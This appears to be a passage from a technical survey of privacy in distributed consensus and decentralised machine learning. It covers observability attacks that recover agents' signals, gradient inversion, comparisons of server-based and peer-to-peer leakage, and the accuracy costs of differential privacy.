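Control engineers had already studied these equations for a different purpose. They call a system observable if someone who watches its outputs can work out its starting state. In *Distributed Function Calculation and Consensus using Linear Iterative Strategies* (2008), Sundaram and Hadjicostis wanted every agent to recover every signal. An agent could then compute any function of the signals, such as the sum of their squares, without waiting for the estimates to converge.

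Let E_i be the matrix that picks out what agent i sees in one round, namely its own estimate and those of its neighbours. Over rounds 0 to L, the agent sees the starting signals multiplied by the observability matrix, which stacks

E_i, E_iW, E_iW², … , E_iW^L.

Agent i can recover agent j's signal if and only if some combination of these rows has a 1 in column j and zeros elsewhere. If the matrix has rank N, the number of agents, the pair (W, E_i) is observable and agent i can recover every agent's signal. For a single attacker, the knowledge matrix contains the same information, because it leaves out only the attacker's own later estimates, which the attacker computed from messages it already had.

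This older work also shows when further messages stop giving an observer new information. If one round adds no independent equation, its rows are linear combinations of earlier rows. Multiplying by W shows that the same is true of every later round. An agent with d neighbours therefore needs at most N − d rounds of messages to learn everything it can. On the four-agent path, agent 1 has one neighbour and needs exactly three rounds.

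Sundaram and Hadjicostis prove that almost any choice of weights lets an agent recover the signals of everyone whose messages can reach it, directly or through others. If agents draw their weights at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exception is zero. Recovery can fail only if certain polynomials in the weights all equal zero, so if one choice of weights works, almost all do. Such a choice exists because agents can give weight to their own estimates. In the paper's example, six agents draw weights between −2 and 2, and each recovers all six signals after three rounds. No method could be faster, because every agent in that network is three links away from some other agent.

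The theorem assumes that every weight can vary independently. Doubly stochastic weights have to satisfy constraints, and designers often make them equal, so the weights used in practice may be among the exceptions, as they are for the star with equal weights. The theorem makes widespread disclosure plausible on ordinary networks, but an operator still has to check the particular W.

Equal weights do not protect agents on paths or rings. Parlangeli and Notarstefano (2011), in *On the reachability and observability of path and cycle graphs*, consider a monitor who reads only selected agents' estimates. On a ring of any size, the estimates of two adjacent agents reveal every signal. Each agent on a ring sees its own estimates and those of both neighbours, so it can always recover every signal. On a path, a monitor who reads just one agent's estimates can recover every signal from any position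 if and only if the number of agents is a power of two. For example, any single agent's estimates are enough on a path of four. On a path of three, a monitor who reads only the middle agent's estimates cannot separate the signals of the two end agents.

Symmetry explains many of the exceptions. *Observability of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Relative Measurements* (2024) proves that one agent's estimates cannot reveal all the signals if the network is symmetric about that agent. The same is true if the Laplacian, a matrix that describes the network's links, has a repeated eigenvalue. Two different patterns of disagreement then fade at the same rate, so the agent cannot tell them apart.

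Participants hear each neighbour separately, which can break the symmetry. In the original ring of four households, swapping B and D leaves the network looking the same from A, and the Laplacian has a repeated eigenvalue. But A hears B announce 12 twice and computes C's reading as 4 × 12 − 20 − 2 × 12 = 4.

### Designing networks that reveal less

In *Design of Communication Networks for Distributed Computation with Privacy Guarantees* (2014), Pequito, Kar and colleagues use observability theory to prevent agents from recovering each other's signals. They choose links and weights to keep the rank of every agent's observability matrix low, because an agent cannot recover more signals than it has independent equations.

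Their building block is a star whose leaves give no weight to their own estimates. After one round, each leaf has replaced its estimate with the centre's. By then the leaves' signals have entered the centre's estimate as a weighted sum, and their proportions relative to each other never change afterwards. A leaf therefore gets only three independent equations, which give its own signal, the centre's signal and one weighted sum of all the leaves' signals. This holds for a star of any size and for any weights on the links. In the earlier star with unequal weights, A could separate the signals of C and D because C and D kept part of their own estimates.

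To build a larger network, the designer first looks for the smallest set of agents whose neighbourhoods together include everyone. These agents become the centres of stars. The designer then removes most of the other links and joins the stars, through their centres where possible. In an example with 14 agents, agents 1, 2 and 3 are the centres of three stars. Agent 4 gets eight independent equations and can recover its own signal and those of agents 1, 2, 3 and 6, but not the other nine.

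The design has several drawbacks. The weights are not doubly stochastic, so agents who want the plain average must rescale their signals beforehand. The centres receive all their leaves' signals, so in the example the three centres could collude to learn every signal. More generally, the method does not hide an agent's signal from direct neighbours, as Ruan, Gao and Wang (2017) point out in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Consensus*. It suits groups in which people trust their own contacts but not their contacts' contacts.

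Later designs try to improve privacy further. *Adaptive Communication Networks with Privacy Guarantees* (2017) adjusts the weights while the system runs, using a measure of how strongly the signals affect what an agent sees. *Distributed design of deterministic discrete-time privacy preserving average consensus for multi-agent systems* (2021) splits each agent's state into several parts so that other agents cannot recover its signal, while the group still reaches the exact average.

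### When the assumptions fail

The basic attack assumes that observers know the weights, that agents update in synchronised rounds and that messages contain exact numbers.

Even when the network is not public, El Mrini and colleagues doubt that agents can keep the weights secret, because every attacker knows at least its own row of W. Several attackers can combine their rows and use the fact that all rows and columns sum to one. In some networks, an agent who knows its own links and the published spectral gap can infer the remaining links.

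Agents can also learn their observability matrices without knowing the network's structure. Sundaram and Hadjicostis propose N practice runs, with a different agent starting at 1 in each run and all the others at 0. The values an agent sees in each run form one column of its observability matrix. Everyone must cooperate, so a single agent trying to learn the others' signals could not impose the procedure. But a group that used it to speed up averaging would give every member the means to recover the others' signals.

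Secret weights that change at random are harder to overcome. In *Dynamics Based Privacy Protection for Average Consensus on Directed Graphs* (Gao and Wang, 2018), each agent spends the first few rounds splitting its number into random shares that add up to the original. Agent 3 on the path, with a signal of 11, might send −7 to agent 2, send 15 to agent 4 and keep 3. The total is unchanged, so the agents still reach the exact average, but agent 2 cannot infer 11 from −7. If agents 2 and 4 collude, they can add up everything that agent 3 sent and kept, which reveals its signal. Secret weights are not always enough, since *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) recovers hidden values from secure sums without knowing the weights.

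The attack still works on a changing network if observers know which weights the agents used in each round. They use the same method, but replace Wᵗ with the product of the successive matrices. El Mrini and colleagues note that a changing network can even increase disclosure, because an attacker may meet more people directly. If the observers do not know who communicated when, the equations have unknown coefficients and the standard method fails.

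The order of contacts also affects which signals can be recovered. In pairwise gossip, suppose agents 2 and 3 on the path average their signals before either meets anyone else. Both then hold 8, and every later message depends on their signals only through the sum. They have learned each other's signals, but no one else can ever separate the two, even with a complete record of who met whom. Synchronised averaging does not protect agent 2 in this way, because its first message always contains its signal.

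Rounding protects distant agents most. On the path of four, if m₀, m₁ and m₂ are agent 2's three messages, agent 1 computes agent 4's signal as

9m₂ − 6m₁ − m₀ − 2,

where 2 is its own signal. Any error in the last message grows ninefold. If agent 2 rounds 49/9 to 5.4, agent 1 gets 5.6 instead of 6, and if it rounds to 5, agent 1 gets 2. The factor triples with each extra link and exceeds a billion for an agent 20 links away. Standard 64-bit numbers, with about 16 significant digits, are still precise enough to recover that agent's signal, but 32-bit numbers, with about seven, are not.

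An observer can partly compensate for errors by collecting more messages. In *Distributed Calculation of Linear Functions in Noisy Networks via Linear Iterations* (Sundaram and Hadjicostis, 2008), every message arrives with random noise. With almost any weights, an agent can still form an unbiased estimate of any weighted sum of the signals, including any single agent's signal, after a limited number of rounds. An unbiased estimate is right on average but may be very imprecise, so a signal's privacy depends on how much noise remains after the observer combines all its messages.

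## Recovering data when agents train a shared model

Agents can also use averaging to train a machine-learning model together. Hospitals, for example, could build a model that recognises a disease in scans without sending one another the scans. In the most popular method, decentralised gradient descent, each agent v keeps its own copy of the model's parameters, θ_v, and does two things in every round:

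θ_v(t+½) = θ_v(t) + g_v(t)

θ_v(t+1) = Σ_u w_vu θ_u(t+½).

The agent first changes its parameters to fit its own data better. Its update, g_v(t), is −η times the gradient of its loss. The loss measures how badly the model fits the agent's data, and the gradient measures how the loss changes with each parameter. The learning rate η scales the update. The agent then sends its new parameters to its neighbours and averages theirs with its own, using doubly stochastic weights as before. Over many rounds, the agents' models should converge on one that fits everyone's data.

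### Separating one agent's updates from another's

Under plain averaging, every message combines the same few signals, so an attacker eventually collects enough equations to solve for them. In training, however, every agent adds a new update in every round, so after T rounds among n agents, an attacker must solve for (n − 1)T unknown updates. An attacker with d neighbours has received only dT messages, which is too few unless every other agent is its neighbour.

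Suppose three agents on a line train a model with a single parameter, which starts at 0 for all of them. The weights are again 1/3 on each link, and the agents' updates are 3, 6 and −3 in every round. Agent 1 is curious and hears only from agent 2. Agent 2 first sends 6, which is its update. The agents then average, which brings agent 2's parameter to (3 + 6 − 3)/3 = 2. Agent 2 adds its next update and sends 8.

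This second message contains two new unknowns, agent 3's first update and agent 2's second, so agent 1 cannot solve for either without an assumption. If it assumes that agent 2's second update is also 6, the rest of the message, 2, must be the average of the three agents' first updates, so agent 3's first update was 3 × 2 − 3 − 6 = −3.

El Mrini and colleagues make this assumption about every agent, treating each agent's update as a fixed part plus random variation that averages to zero. Each agent then has one unknown instead of one for every round. The attackers first subtract everything in the messages that came from their own parameters, as agent 1 did with its 3. They then build a version of the knowledge matrix that adds up each agent's influence over all rounds so far, because a constant update enters the network again every round.

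The equations no longer hold exactly, so the attackers use least squares. They choose the fixed updates that minimize the sum of squared differences between the predicted and real messages. The attack is easier if agents average several times between updates, as some do to speed up agreement, because training then resembles plain averaging.

Small departures from the assumption can cause large errors. If agent 2's second update is 5.7 instead of 6, its message is 7.7, and agent 1 estimates agent 3's update as −3.9. The error triples over a single link, as rounding errors did under plain averaging.

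### From gradients to data

An attacker who has an agent's update can try to work out the data behind it, which researchers call gradient inversion. For simple models this takes only division. Suppose households train a logistic regression, a basic model for yes-or-no questions, to predict whether a household owns an electric car from its daytime and night-time electricity use. One household used 4 kilowatt-hours by day and 10 by night and has no car, but the model gives it a 20 per cent chance of owning one, so the prediction is 0.2 too high. The gradient is this error multiplied by each input, which gives 0.8 and 2, plus the error itself, 0.2, for the model's constant term. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives the household's electricity use, 4 and 10. The attacker can also tell that the household has no car, since the error would otherwise have been negative.

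Recovering data from a neural network's gradient usually requires trial and error. The attacker starts with a random image, calculates the gradient it would produce and compares this with the real gradient. It then alters the image to reduce the difference and repeats these steps, often hundreds of times. The method works to the extent that similar gradients come from similar data. The attacker also needs to know the parameters at which the agent calculated its gradient.

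An agent with many data points sends a gradient averaged over a batch of them. Averaging used to offer some protection, but *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) shows that it can offer very little. The attack finds a neuron in the network's first layer that responds to only one image in the batch, and recovers that image by the same kind of division. It then subtracts the image's contribution from the rest of the gradient, which can leave other neurons with only one image each and allow the attack to continue. An observer who doesn't interfere with training recovers 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

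The attack works on networks whose first layer connects every input to every neuron, and starts from an exact gradient. El Mrini and colleagues' method yields only estimates for distant agents, whose errors could build up with each subtraction, so the two attacks may not combine well. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists other advances, including attacks that accumulate information over several rounds and attacks that recover text.

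### How far the attack reaches

El Mrini and colleagues tested their method on a line of 31 agents, each holding one image, with the attacker at one end and the most distant agent 30 links away. When the agents trained a logistic regression on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attacker recovered recognisable images from agents up to 28 links away. When they trained a small convolutional neural network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the attacker's reconstructions were accurate up to 26 links away. The attacker needed only about as many rounds as the line had links.

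The researchers also used a network of 15 families in fifteenth-century Florence, linked by marriage. Each family in turn played the attacker, and most could reconstruct a large share of the other families' images. The exceptions were at the edge of the network. A reconstruction counted as successful even if its pixels were typically off by up to about a third of the full brightness range. This criterion is lenient, but the researchers describe many of the reconstructed images as visually very good.

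The experiments took place under conditions that favour the attacker:

- **Learning rate:** The updates must change slowly, which requires a small learning rate. It was 10⁻⁵ on the Florentine network and 10⁻⁶ for the digits on the line. When the researchers raised it too far, accurate reconstruction became impossible. Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, used rates of 0.001 to 0.01 to train their models, at least a hundred times higher.
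- **Timing:** The attack began when training had nearly converged. Agents' updates don't usually vanish at that point. They settle at values that pull the model in different directions and cancel out across the network, which makes them nearly constant.
- **Similar parameters:** The agents' copies of the model need to be close together, so that differences between messages mainly reflect the updates. This is easy to satisfy, because agents normally start from the same parameters and end up agreeing.
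- **One data point per agent:** The attacker did not have to separate several images in one gradient.

The attacker also knew the network and its weights. Errors grow quickly with distance, so the attack's success at 28 links suggests that the updates were almost perfectly constant. The experiments show that distance alone cannot guarantee privacy, but they do not show how often ordinary training would expose distant agents.

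### Does removing the server help?

Most systems that train models on scattered data use federated learning, in which agents send their updates or parameters to a central server that averages them and returns the result. The server has access to everything the agents send, so many engineers assumed that removing it would improve privacy.

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, argue that training without a central server makes privacy worse. An ordinary participant sees only the average of everyone's contributions when there is a server, but without one it sees each neighbour's parameters separately, and these mostly reflect the data of that neighbour and of agents close by. In a chain where agents weight all the parameters they average equally, an update reaches the agent at the end with a weight of ½ if it comes from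 a direct neighbour and 1/54 if it comes from four links away.

They measured the leakage with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular record was in an agent's training data. The attack works because models tend to fit their training data better than other data. On several networks, including a real social network of 32 people, agents leaked more to their neighbours than participants in a server-based system leaked to one another. The difference disappeared only once the agents' models had become the same.

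More links spread information faster and reduce this leakage, but they also let agents see more of one another's messages. To find a neighbour's latest update, an attacker must subtract the parameters the neighbour held before the update from those it then sent. The earlier parameters are the average of what the neighbour and its own neighbours sent in the previous round. If the attacker hears from all of them, it can compute this average and recover the update exactly, even at a high learning rate. In the line of three, agent 1 cannot do this to agent 2 because it doesn't hear from agent 3, but a link between agents 1 and 3 would make it possible.

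The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's contacts in advance, since it can try different combinations of its own neighbours until one fits. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to reconstruct images from batches of 16. They conclude that no network without a server protects agents from a curious peer as well as a server-based system does. A peer with enough links can also learn as much as a server, so removing the server may let many peers learn what only the server could before.

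This conclusion depends on trusting the server. *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (Ji, Heusdens and colleagues, 2024) objects that people often remove the server because they don't trust it. The paper uses mutual information to measure how much an average observer learns about another agent's gradient. A curious server sees every gradient, whereas a curious peer sees only its neighbours'. The average leakage to a peer, as a fraction of the leakage to a server, therefore equals the fraction of possible links that exist. In a network of 50 agents with four neighbours each, this is about 8 per cent.

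If the server uses secure aggregation, and so receives only the sum of the gradients, the ranking reverses and the server-based system leaks least. An observer in that system can see essentially the same information as the ordinary participant Pasquini and colleagues studied. The two groups therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, and differ mainly over whether to treat the server as an observer.

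The calculation by Ji and colleagues probably understates what peers can learn. It includes only neighbours' gradients, but under their learning rule agents average the same gradients repeatedly, so later messages also carry information about distant agents. By this count, agent 1 on the earlier path of four agents could learn only one of the other three signals, but it can recover all three. Ji and colleagues tested gradient inversion on a network of ten agents and found the ranking they had predicted, but they gave the attacker only an average gradient for agents who were not its neighbours.

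### A different learning rule

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, also find that removing the server helps, but their agents learn differently, using the distributed optimisation methods ADMM and PDMM. In each round, an agent looks for parameters that fit its own data, while extra variables on each link push it to agree with its neighbours. The agents choose random starting values for these variables and exchange them over encrypted channels. After that, they send only the changes, unencrypted.

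The random values do not affect the model on which the agents finally agree, but they hide individual gradients. Yu and colleagues consider a group of colluding agents who can also read every unencrypted message. These attackers learn three things about an honest agent:

- its gradient plus a random offset, provided that it has an honest neighbour
- the change in its gradient from one round to the next, because the offset stays the same and cancels out
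- the sum of the gradients of all honest agents connected to it through other honest agents.

In the server-based system used for comparison, the attackers read every gradient directly. Yu and colleagues prove that the attackers always learn at least as much in this system as in the decentralised one. The same trick does not help a server-based system, because it requires at least as many links as agents, and the system's star-shaped network has one link too few.

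The two systems sometimes leak equally, which the proof allows. In the logistic regression for electric cars, suppose the household's prediction error falls from 0.2 to 0.15. The three parts of the gradient change by −0.2, −0.5 and −0.05, and dividing the first two by the third again gives 4 and 10. The advantage also disappears if all agents but one collude, because the sum of the honest gradients is then that agent's gradient.

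Tests on neural networks did show a privacy advantage over the server-based system. With 50 agents holding two images each, attackers reconstructed clearer images from the server-based system throughout training. Tests with other image sets, models and versions of the attack generally gave similar results. Gradients also stop changing as training converges, so the later changes revealed very little. In decentralised gradient descent, by contrast, El Mrini and colleagues' attack works best near convergence.

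The comparison still favours the decentralised system, because agents in the server-based system send their gradients unencrypted. If they encrypted their links and trusted the server, colluding agents would see only the averaged result, a case the theorem does not cover.

| Study | How agents learn without a server | Observer in the server-based system | Which system leaks less |
|---|---|---|---|
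| Pasquini and colleagues | Update, then average parameters | Another participant, who sees only averages | Server-based |
| Ji and colleagues | Average gradients | The server, which sees every gradient | Decentralised |
| Yu and colleagues | Distributed optimisation with random starting values | Colluders and an eavesdropper, who see every gradient | Decentralised, or equal |

### Later evidence

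*From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the learning rule matters as much as the shape of the network. The survey finds that most decentralised systems still alternate between updating and averaging, and that few use distributed optimisation. The advantage that Yu and colleagues proved therefore does not apply to most existing methods. The survey's lead author, Qiongxiu Li, also worked on both studies that favour decentralisation, so the survey is not independent of them.

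Touat and colleagues instead compare decentralised systems with one another, using membership inference on networks of up to 150 agents. Privacy improved when information mixed faster, either because agents had more neighbours or because their neighbours changed during training. When each agent had two neighbours, the attack's accuracy ranged from 72 to 99 per cent across four datasets on a fixed network, and from 67 to 95 per cent on one that kept changing, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Leakage rose when agents held different kinds of data, as they often would in practice.

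These results support Pasquini and colleagues' claim that poor mixing exposes agents. The experiments cannot test whether additional links also give curious peers more power, because the observer sees every agent's model regardless of the network's structure. The observer also sets its guessing threshold using the victim's training data, so the accuracy figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a real attacker would achieve.

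In *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026), Yu and colleagues still describe researchers as divided over whether decentralisation helps.

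## Adding noise to estimates and what it costs in accuracy

An attacker who collects exact messages can solve for the signals behind them. Agents can prevent this by adding random noise before sharing. Suppose the four households on the ring each want ε = 0.5 and treat two readings as adjacent if they differ by at most one kilowatt-hour. Each household adds noise to its reading, drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/0.5 = 2, and the households then average the noisy readings as before.

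| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 20 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Noise | −1.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| Starting estimate | 18.7 | 14.4 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 11.2 |

The households now agree on 11.2 instead of 11. If A, B and D collude, they can still subtract their own starting estimates from the total of 44.8, but they get C's noisy estimate of 4.6 instead of its reading of 4. The knowledge matrix also still works, but it recovers only noisy readings.

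### Signal DP and network DP

Papachristou and Rahimian study this method with two levels of protection. Signal DP protects only an agent's own signal. Network DP also protects the estimates the agent has just received from its neighbours, because the agent's next message depends on them and could reveal information about those neighbours. Under network DP, two inputs are adjacent if the signal and the neighbours' estimates together differ by at most one unit.

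The amount of noise depends on how much a one-unit change in an input can change the agent's message. A one-unit change in the signal changes the message by at most Δ, the sensitivity. A one-unit change in a neighbour's estimate changes the message by the weight on that link. If a is the largest such weight, the noise scale is Δ/ε for signal DP and max{a, Δ}/ε for network DP. When agents average their raw readings, Δ is 1 and no weight exceeds 1, so the two scales are the same. They differ when agents average a function that changes slowly, such as the logarithm of a large number.

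Network DP gives weaker protection than its name suggests. When agents add noise only at the start, Papachristou and Rahimian's proof requires W to be invertible, and the matrix for the ring of four is not. The proof also covers only one estimate at a time. They acknowledge that information about neighbours can leak across several estimates, and that protecting against someone who eavesdrops k times requires a budget of ε/k for each estimate.

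### Two sources of error

Papachristou and Rahimian split the total error into two parts. The cost of privacy is the distance between the noisy estimates and those the agents would have reached without noise. The cost of decentralisation is the distance between the noiseless estimates and the right answer. For a fixed set of signals, the right answer is the average that someone with all the data would compute. Ignoring constant factors, the total error after t rounds is at most

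nβᵗ(M + Δ/ε) + Δ/ε,

where n is the number of agents and M is the largest starting value, ignoring its sign and the noise.

The term nβᵗM is the error due to decentralisation, and it shrinks as the agents' estimates draw together. The other two terms are the error due to privacy. The first, nβᵗΔ/ε, arises because the noise in each agent's estimate is at first mostly its own, and this term shrinks at the same rate as nβᵗM. The second, Δ/ε, never shrinks, because averaging preserves the mean of the agents' noise just as it preserves the mean of their signals.

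The bound applies to the square root of the sum of all agents' squared errors. A typical agent's error is smaller than this total by a factor of √n, so its permanent part is about Δ/(ε√n), and agents lose less accuracy in larger groups.

Extra rounds stop helping once the fading terms are smaller than the permanent term. With 100 agents, M = 20, Δ = ε = 1 and β = 0.9, the bound reaches that point after about 73 rounds. The agents cannot remove the remaining error, however they process the same noisy numbers.

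### Why agents add noise only once

For a fixed signal, the post-processing theorem makes it unnecessary for agents to add fresh noise to every message. Doing so also reduces accuracy, because W preserves the sum of the estimates and each new batch of noise therefore stays in the average permanently. Papachristou and Rahimian show that the expected squared error then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the estimates never converge.

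The following table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the final average, with Δ = ε = 1.

| Who adds the noise | Formula | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted curator, once | √2/n | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| Each agent, once | √2/√n | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Each agent, in each of 50 rounds | √50 × √2/√n | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Agents would also end up at 1.0 if they announced the same reading 50 times with a total budget of 1. Each announcement would have a budget of 1/50 and noise 50 times as large. Averaging the 50 announcements would reduce that noise by a factor of about seven, leaving it about seven times as large as in a single announcement with the full budget.

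As with the average of people's ages, the curator has to hide a change of only 1/100, while each agent has to hide a change of 1. The agents would need a network of 10,000 to match the accuracy a curator can achieve with 100.

Tallapragada, Nozari and Cortés (2015), in *Differentially Private Average Consensus*, prove that adding noise once is best within a broad family of methods. In this family, agents add Laplace noise in every round, with a scale that shrinks by a constant factor each time. Each agent also chooses how much of its own noise to keep in its estimate. If it keeps all of it, its next estimate is a mixture of noisy messages, with no raw signal left. Otherwise, part of the raw signal remains, and later noise has to hide that part as well.

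For given budgets ε₁, …, εₙ and a permitted change of one unit, the lowest variance that any method in the family can approach is

(2/n²) × (1/ε₁² + … + 1/εₙ²).

Adding noise once achieves it. With 100 agents and a budget of ε = 1 each, the formula gives the standard deviation of 0.14 in the table. Agents can choose their budgets independently without weakening one another's privacy, but everyone shares the loss of accuracy. If one of the 100 agents chooses ε = 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 0.14 to 0.20.

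Tallapragada and colleagues simulated a network of 50 agents with ε = 0.1, running each setting 10,000 times. The final average varied least, and the agents settled fastest, when they kept all of their first noise and added almost none afterwards. For this case, their formula gives a standard deviation of 2, with a true average of around 50. The shape of the network affects how quickly the agents agree but not the accuracy of the result.

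Accuracy falls quickly as privacy gets stronger. In simulations for *Differential Privacy on Affine Manifolds* (2026), the Laplace noise scale had to rise from 1 to 10 to 100 as ε fell from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, and the error rose too.

### Why a private average cannot be exact

Tallapragada and colleagues also prove that no differentially private method can bring agents to the exact average, whatever noise it uses. Suppose one could, and that C's reading is either 4 or 5, so the average is either 11 or 11.25. After enough rounds, the households' estimates would almost certainly be within 0.1 of the correct average. An observer who reads every message and knows the other three households' readings could recompute those three households' estimates, see which average they are approaching, and work out C's reading.

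Let η be a small probability that the estimates are still further away than that. The messages that lead the other households to about 11 then have a probability of at least 1 − η if C used 4, and at most η if C used 5. Differential privacy requires

1 − η ≤ e^ε × η,

which means that η must be at least 1/(1 + e^ε). With ε = 0.5, this is 38 per cent. Exact convergence would eventually push η below any positive number, so the two requirements contradict each other.

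The proof covers every finite ε and even the weakest standard definition of convergence. *Differential Private Noise Adding Mechanism and Its Application on Consensus* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for methods that add noise to ordinary averaging, by showing that privacy and exact convergence place conflicting conditions on the noise. Under the looser (ε, δ) definition of privacy, exact convergence would require δ to be 1, which gives no protection.

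By this argument, agents must sometimes miss the average by only about half the amount that one agent can move it, which is 0.005 for 100 agents and a one-unit change. That is well below the error of 0.14 when agents add noise individually, and below the curator's 0.014. The gap between those two errors arises because an observer can read each agent's messages separately, whereas a curator publishes only the combined result. The error due to the impossibility of exact averaging is too small to explain it.

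Agents that need the exact average have to accept a different kind of protection. They can add noise that cancels out across the network, or use another measure of privacy, as *Provably Private Distributed Averaging Consensus* (2022) does.

### When new signals keep arriving

Agents who receive a new signal every round do need new noise every round, since the old noise does not hide the new signal. Their error can nevertheless fall towards zero. In Papachristou and Rahimian's method for signal DP, each agent adds Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε to its new signal and gives the result weight 1/t. The total error is at most, ignoring constants and the effect of β,

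(n/√t) × (Δ/ε + √V),

where V is the variance of the signals, or of the function of them that the agents average. The right answer is now the expected value of the distribution that produces the signals, which no finite amount of data reveals exactly.

The error from privacy noise, the term with Δ/ε, shrinks over time because each signal gets its own independent noise. After t rounds, an estimate contains t rounds of noise, each weighted by about 1/t. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √t, and dividing by t leaves 1/√t. The term with √V shrinks for the same reason. Papachristou and Rahimian attribute that term to decentralisation, but much of it is ordinary sampling error that a curator would also face.

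The factor n makes the bound pessimistic. Once information has spread through the network, the noise in a typical agent's estimate has a standard deviation of about √2Δ/(ε√(nt)). For 100 agents with Δ = ε = 1, this is 0.02 after 50 rounds, compared with 1.0 when the agents add noise to the same signals 50 times.

This accuracy depends on protecting each day's signal separately. If a household goes away for two weeks, 14 of its signals change together. With ε = 0.5 a day, the total ε for the absence is 7, so an observer's odds that nobody was home could rise by a factor of up to e⁷, or about 1,100. The observer could become almost certain of the absence even though each day's signal was reasonably well protected.

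Network DP is harder to provide for a stream. Under the usual rule, an agent gives its neighbours' estimates nearly full weight in every round, so hiding them would require noise that never shrinks. Papachristou and Rahimian therefore have the agent multiply its neighbours' usual weights by 1/t in round t, give its new signal a weight of 1/t, and give the remaining weight to its own previous estimate. The required noise then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but information spreads much more slowly.

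The error bounds have the same form for both kinds of protection, so they understate the loss of accuracy. Under the new rule, the agents' average variance after many rounds is at least a third of what each would have if it averaged only its own noisy signals, however large the network is. An agent working alone would not need any noise, so cooperation can help a typical agent only if the noise has less than twice the variance of the signals. Under signal DP, cooperation divides the variance by almost n, the number of agents.

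### Later claims of exact convergence

Several recent papers claim to combine differential privacy with exact convergence. They mostly concern optimisation, in which agents look for the parameters that minimise their total loss, for example when training a shared model. The claims are compatible with the impossibility proof, but for different reasons.

In *Local Differential Privacy for Distributed Stochastic Aggregative Optimization with Guaranteed Optimality*, Chen and Wang (2025) prove that their agents approach the exact optimum while the total privacy budget stays finite over infinitely many rounds. They say several of their group's earlier methods achieve the same for simpler problems.

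This is possible because of how they define adjacent inputs. Each agent receives an endless stream of data points, and two streams are adjacent if they differ in one point. The agents seek the parameters that work best for the whole population the data come from. Changing one point does not change the population, so both streams have the same right answer. The impossibility proof does not apply here because it needs two adjacent inputs with different right answers, as when C's reading changes from 4 to 5.

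The agents reuse their old data in every round, so each round consumes some of the privacy budget. The total privacy loss can stay finite because each data point makes up a smaller share of the dataset as it grows, and the agents make smaller updates over time. The privacy guarantee does not hide a lasting difference in an agent's data. If a hospital's patients differ from those elsewhere, every data point reflects the difference, and so do the best parameters for the group.

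*Local Differential Privacy via Dynamic Quantization in Distributed Online Stochastic Optimization* (2026) also reports convergence to the optimum under a privacy guarantee that covers infinitely many rounds. Its agents learn from data that arrive over time and protect their messages by rounding them at random. The guarantee has ε = 0 but a positive δ, which bounds how much the probability of any outcome can change.

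In *Distributed Nonconvex Optimization with Double Privacy Protection and Exact Convergence*, Ou, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim because they protect an agent's entire loss function. They call two functions adjacent if their gradients never differ by more than a fixed amount. Replacing a function with an adjacent one can move the optimum, so this definition does not avoid the impossibility argument.

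The explanation here is that Ou and colleagues prove convergence as the number of rounds grows without limit, but privacy only for a fixed number of rounds, K. Their noise shrinks by a factor r in each round, and their formula for the privacy budget, ε, adds up terms proportional to 1/r, 1/r², and so on up to 1/r^K. With r = 0.9, the sum is about 19 after 10 rounds, 1,900 after 50 and 376,000 after 100. To keep ε fixed for longer runs, agents would have to increase their initial noise at least in proportion to K, and the paper's bound on the error would then no longer shrink. Ou and colleagues also cite a proof that gradient tracking, a popular method in which agents also share estimates of the average gradient, cannot combine ε-differential privacy with exact convergence.

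In *Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates*, Maithripala, Qiu and Lin (2026) prove ε-differential privacy for an unlimited number of rounds, again with shrinking Laplace noise. But they prove convergence only in the mean, and the agents' final answer is a random point, much as the four households ended at 11.2 instead of 11.

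### How much a one-unit guarantee protects

Which inputs count as adjacent also matters in practice. *Customized Local Differential Privacy for Multi-Agent Distributed Optimization* (2018) notes that databases can differ by one record but functions have no natural equivalent, so designers must decide which differences to hide. *Differentially Private Distributed Constrained Optimization* (2014) bases this decision on the kinds of user activity that should stay private.

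Papachristou and Rahimian instead protect a difference of one unit, whatever the unit is. They tested their methods on the US power grid, a network of 4,941 stations and 6,594 links. They generated artificial consumption figures from a log-normal distribution, so the logarithms follow a bell curve, with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The stations estimated the mean of the logarithms from either one signal each or 100 each. Signal DP caused no visible slowdown in any of these tests.

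This guarantee is mathematically valid for tiny changes, but it would not hide anything an attacker is likely to care about. A typical station's signal is about 22,000 units, so a one-unit change is less than 0.005 per cent of it and barely changes its logarithm. The method therefore adds almost no noise. With ε = 1, a station's first message would reveal its consumption to within about 0.1 per cent, or 23 units, 95 per cent of the time.

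Network DP at ε = 1 noticeably reduced accuracy in the same experiment. Two neighbouring stations that each have three neighbours give each other a weight of ⅓. A one-unit change in a neighbour's estimate can therefore move a station's message by ⅓, about 1,900 times the sensitivity used for a typical station's own signal. The estimates are logarithms, so one unit is a large change, equivalent to multiplying consumption by about 2.7.

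### When the sensitivity has no limit

The other experiment used real electricity readings from 969 German households over 1,096 days. The data included no social network, so Papachristou and Rahimian placed the households at random on a square and linked those close together, which gave 13,236 links. The readings roughly followed a log-normal distribution with a typical value of about 5 kilowatt-hours a day, but some were close to zero.

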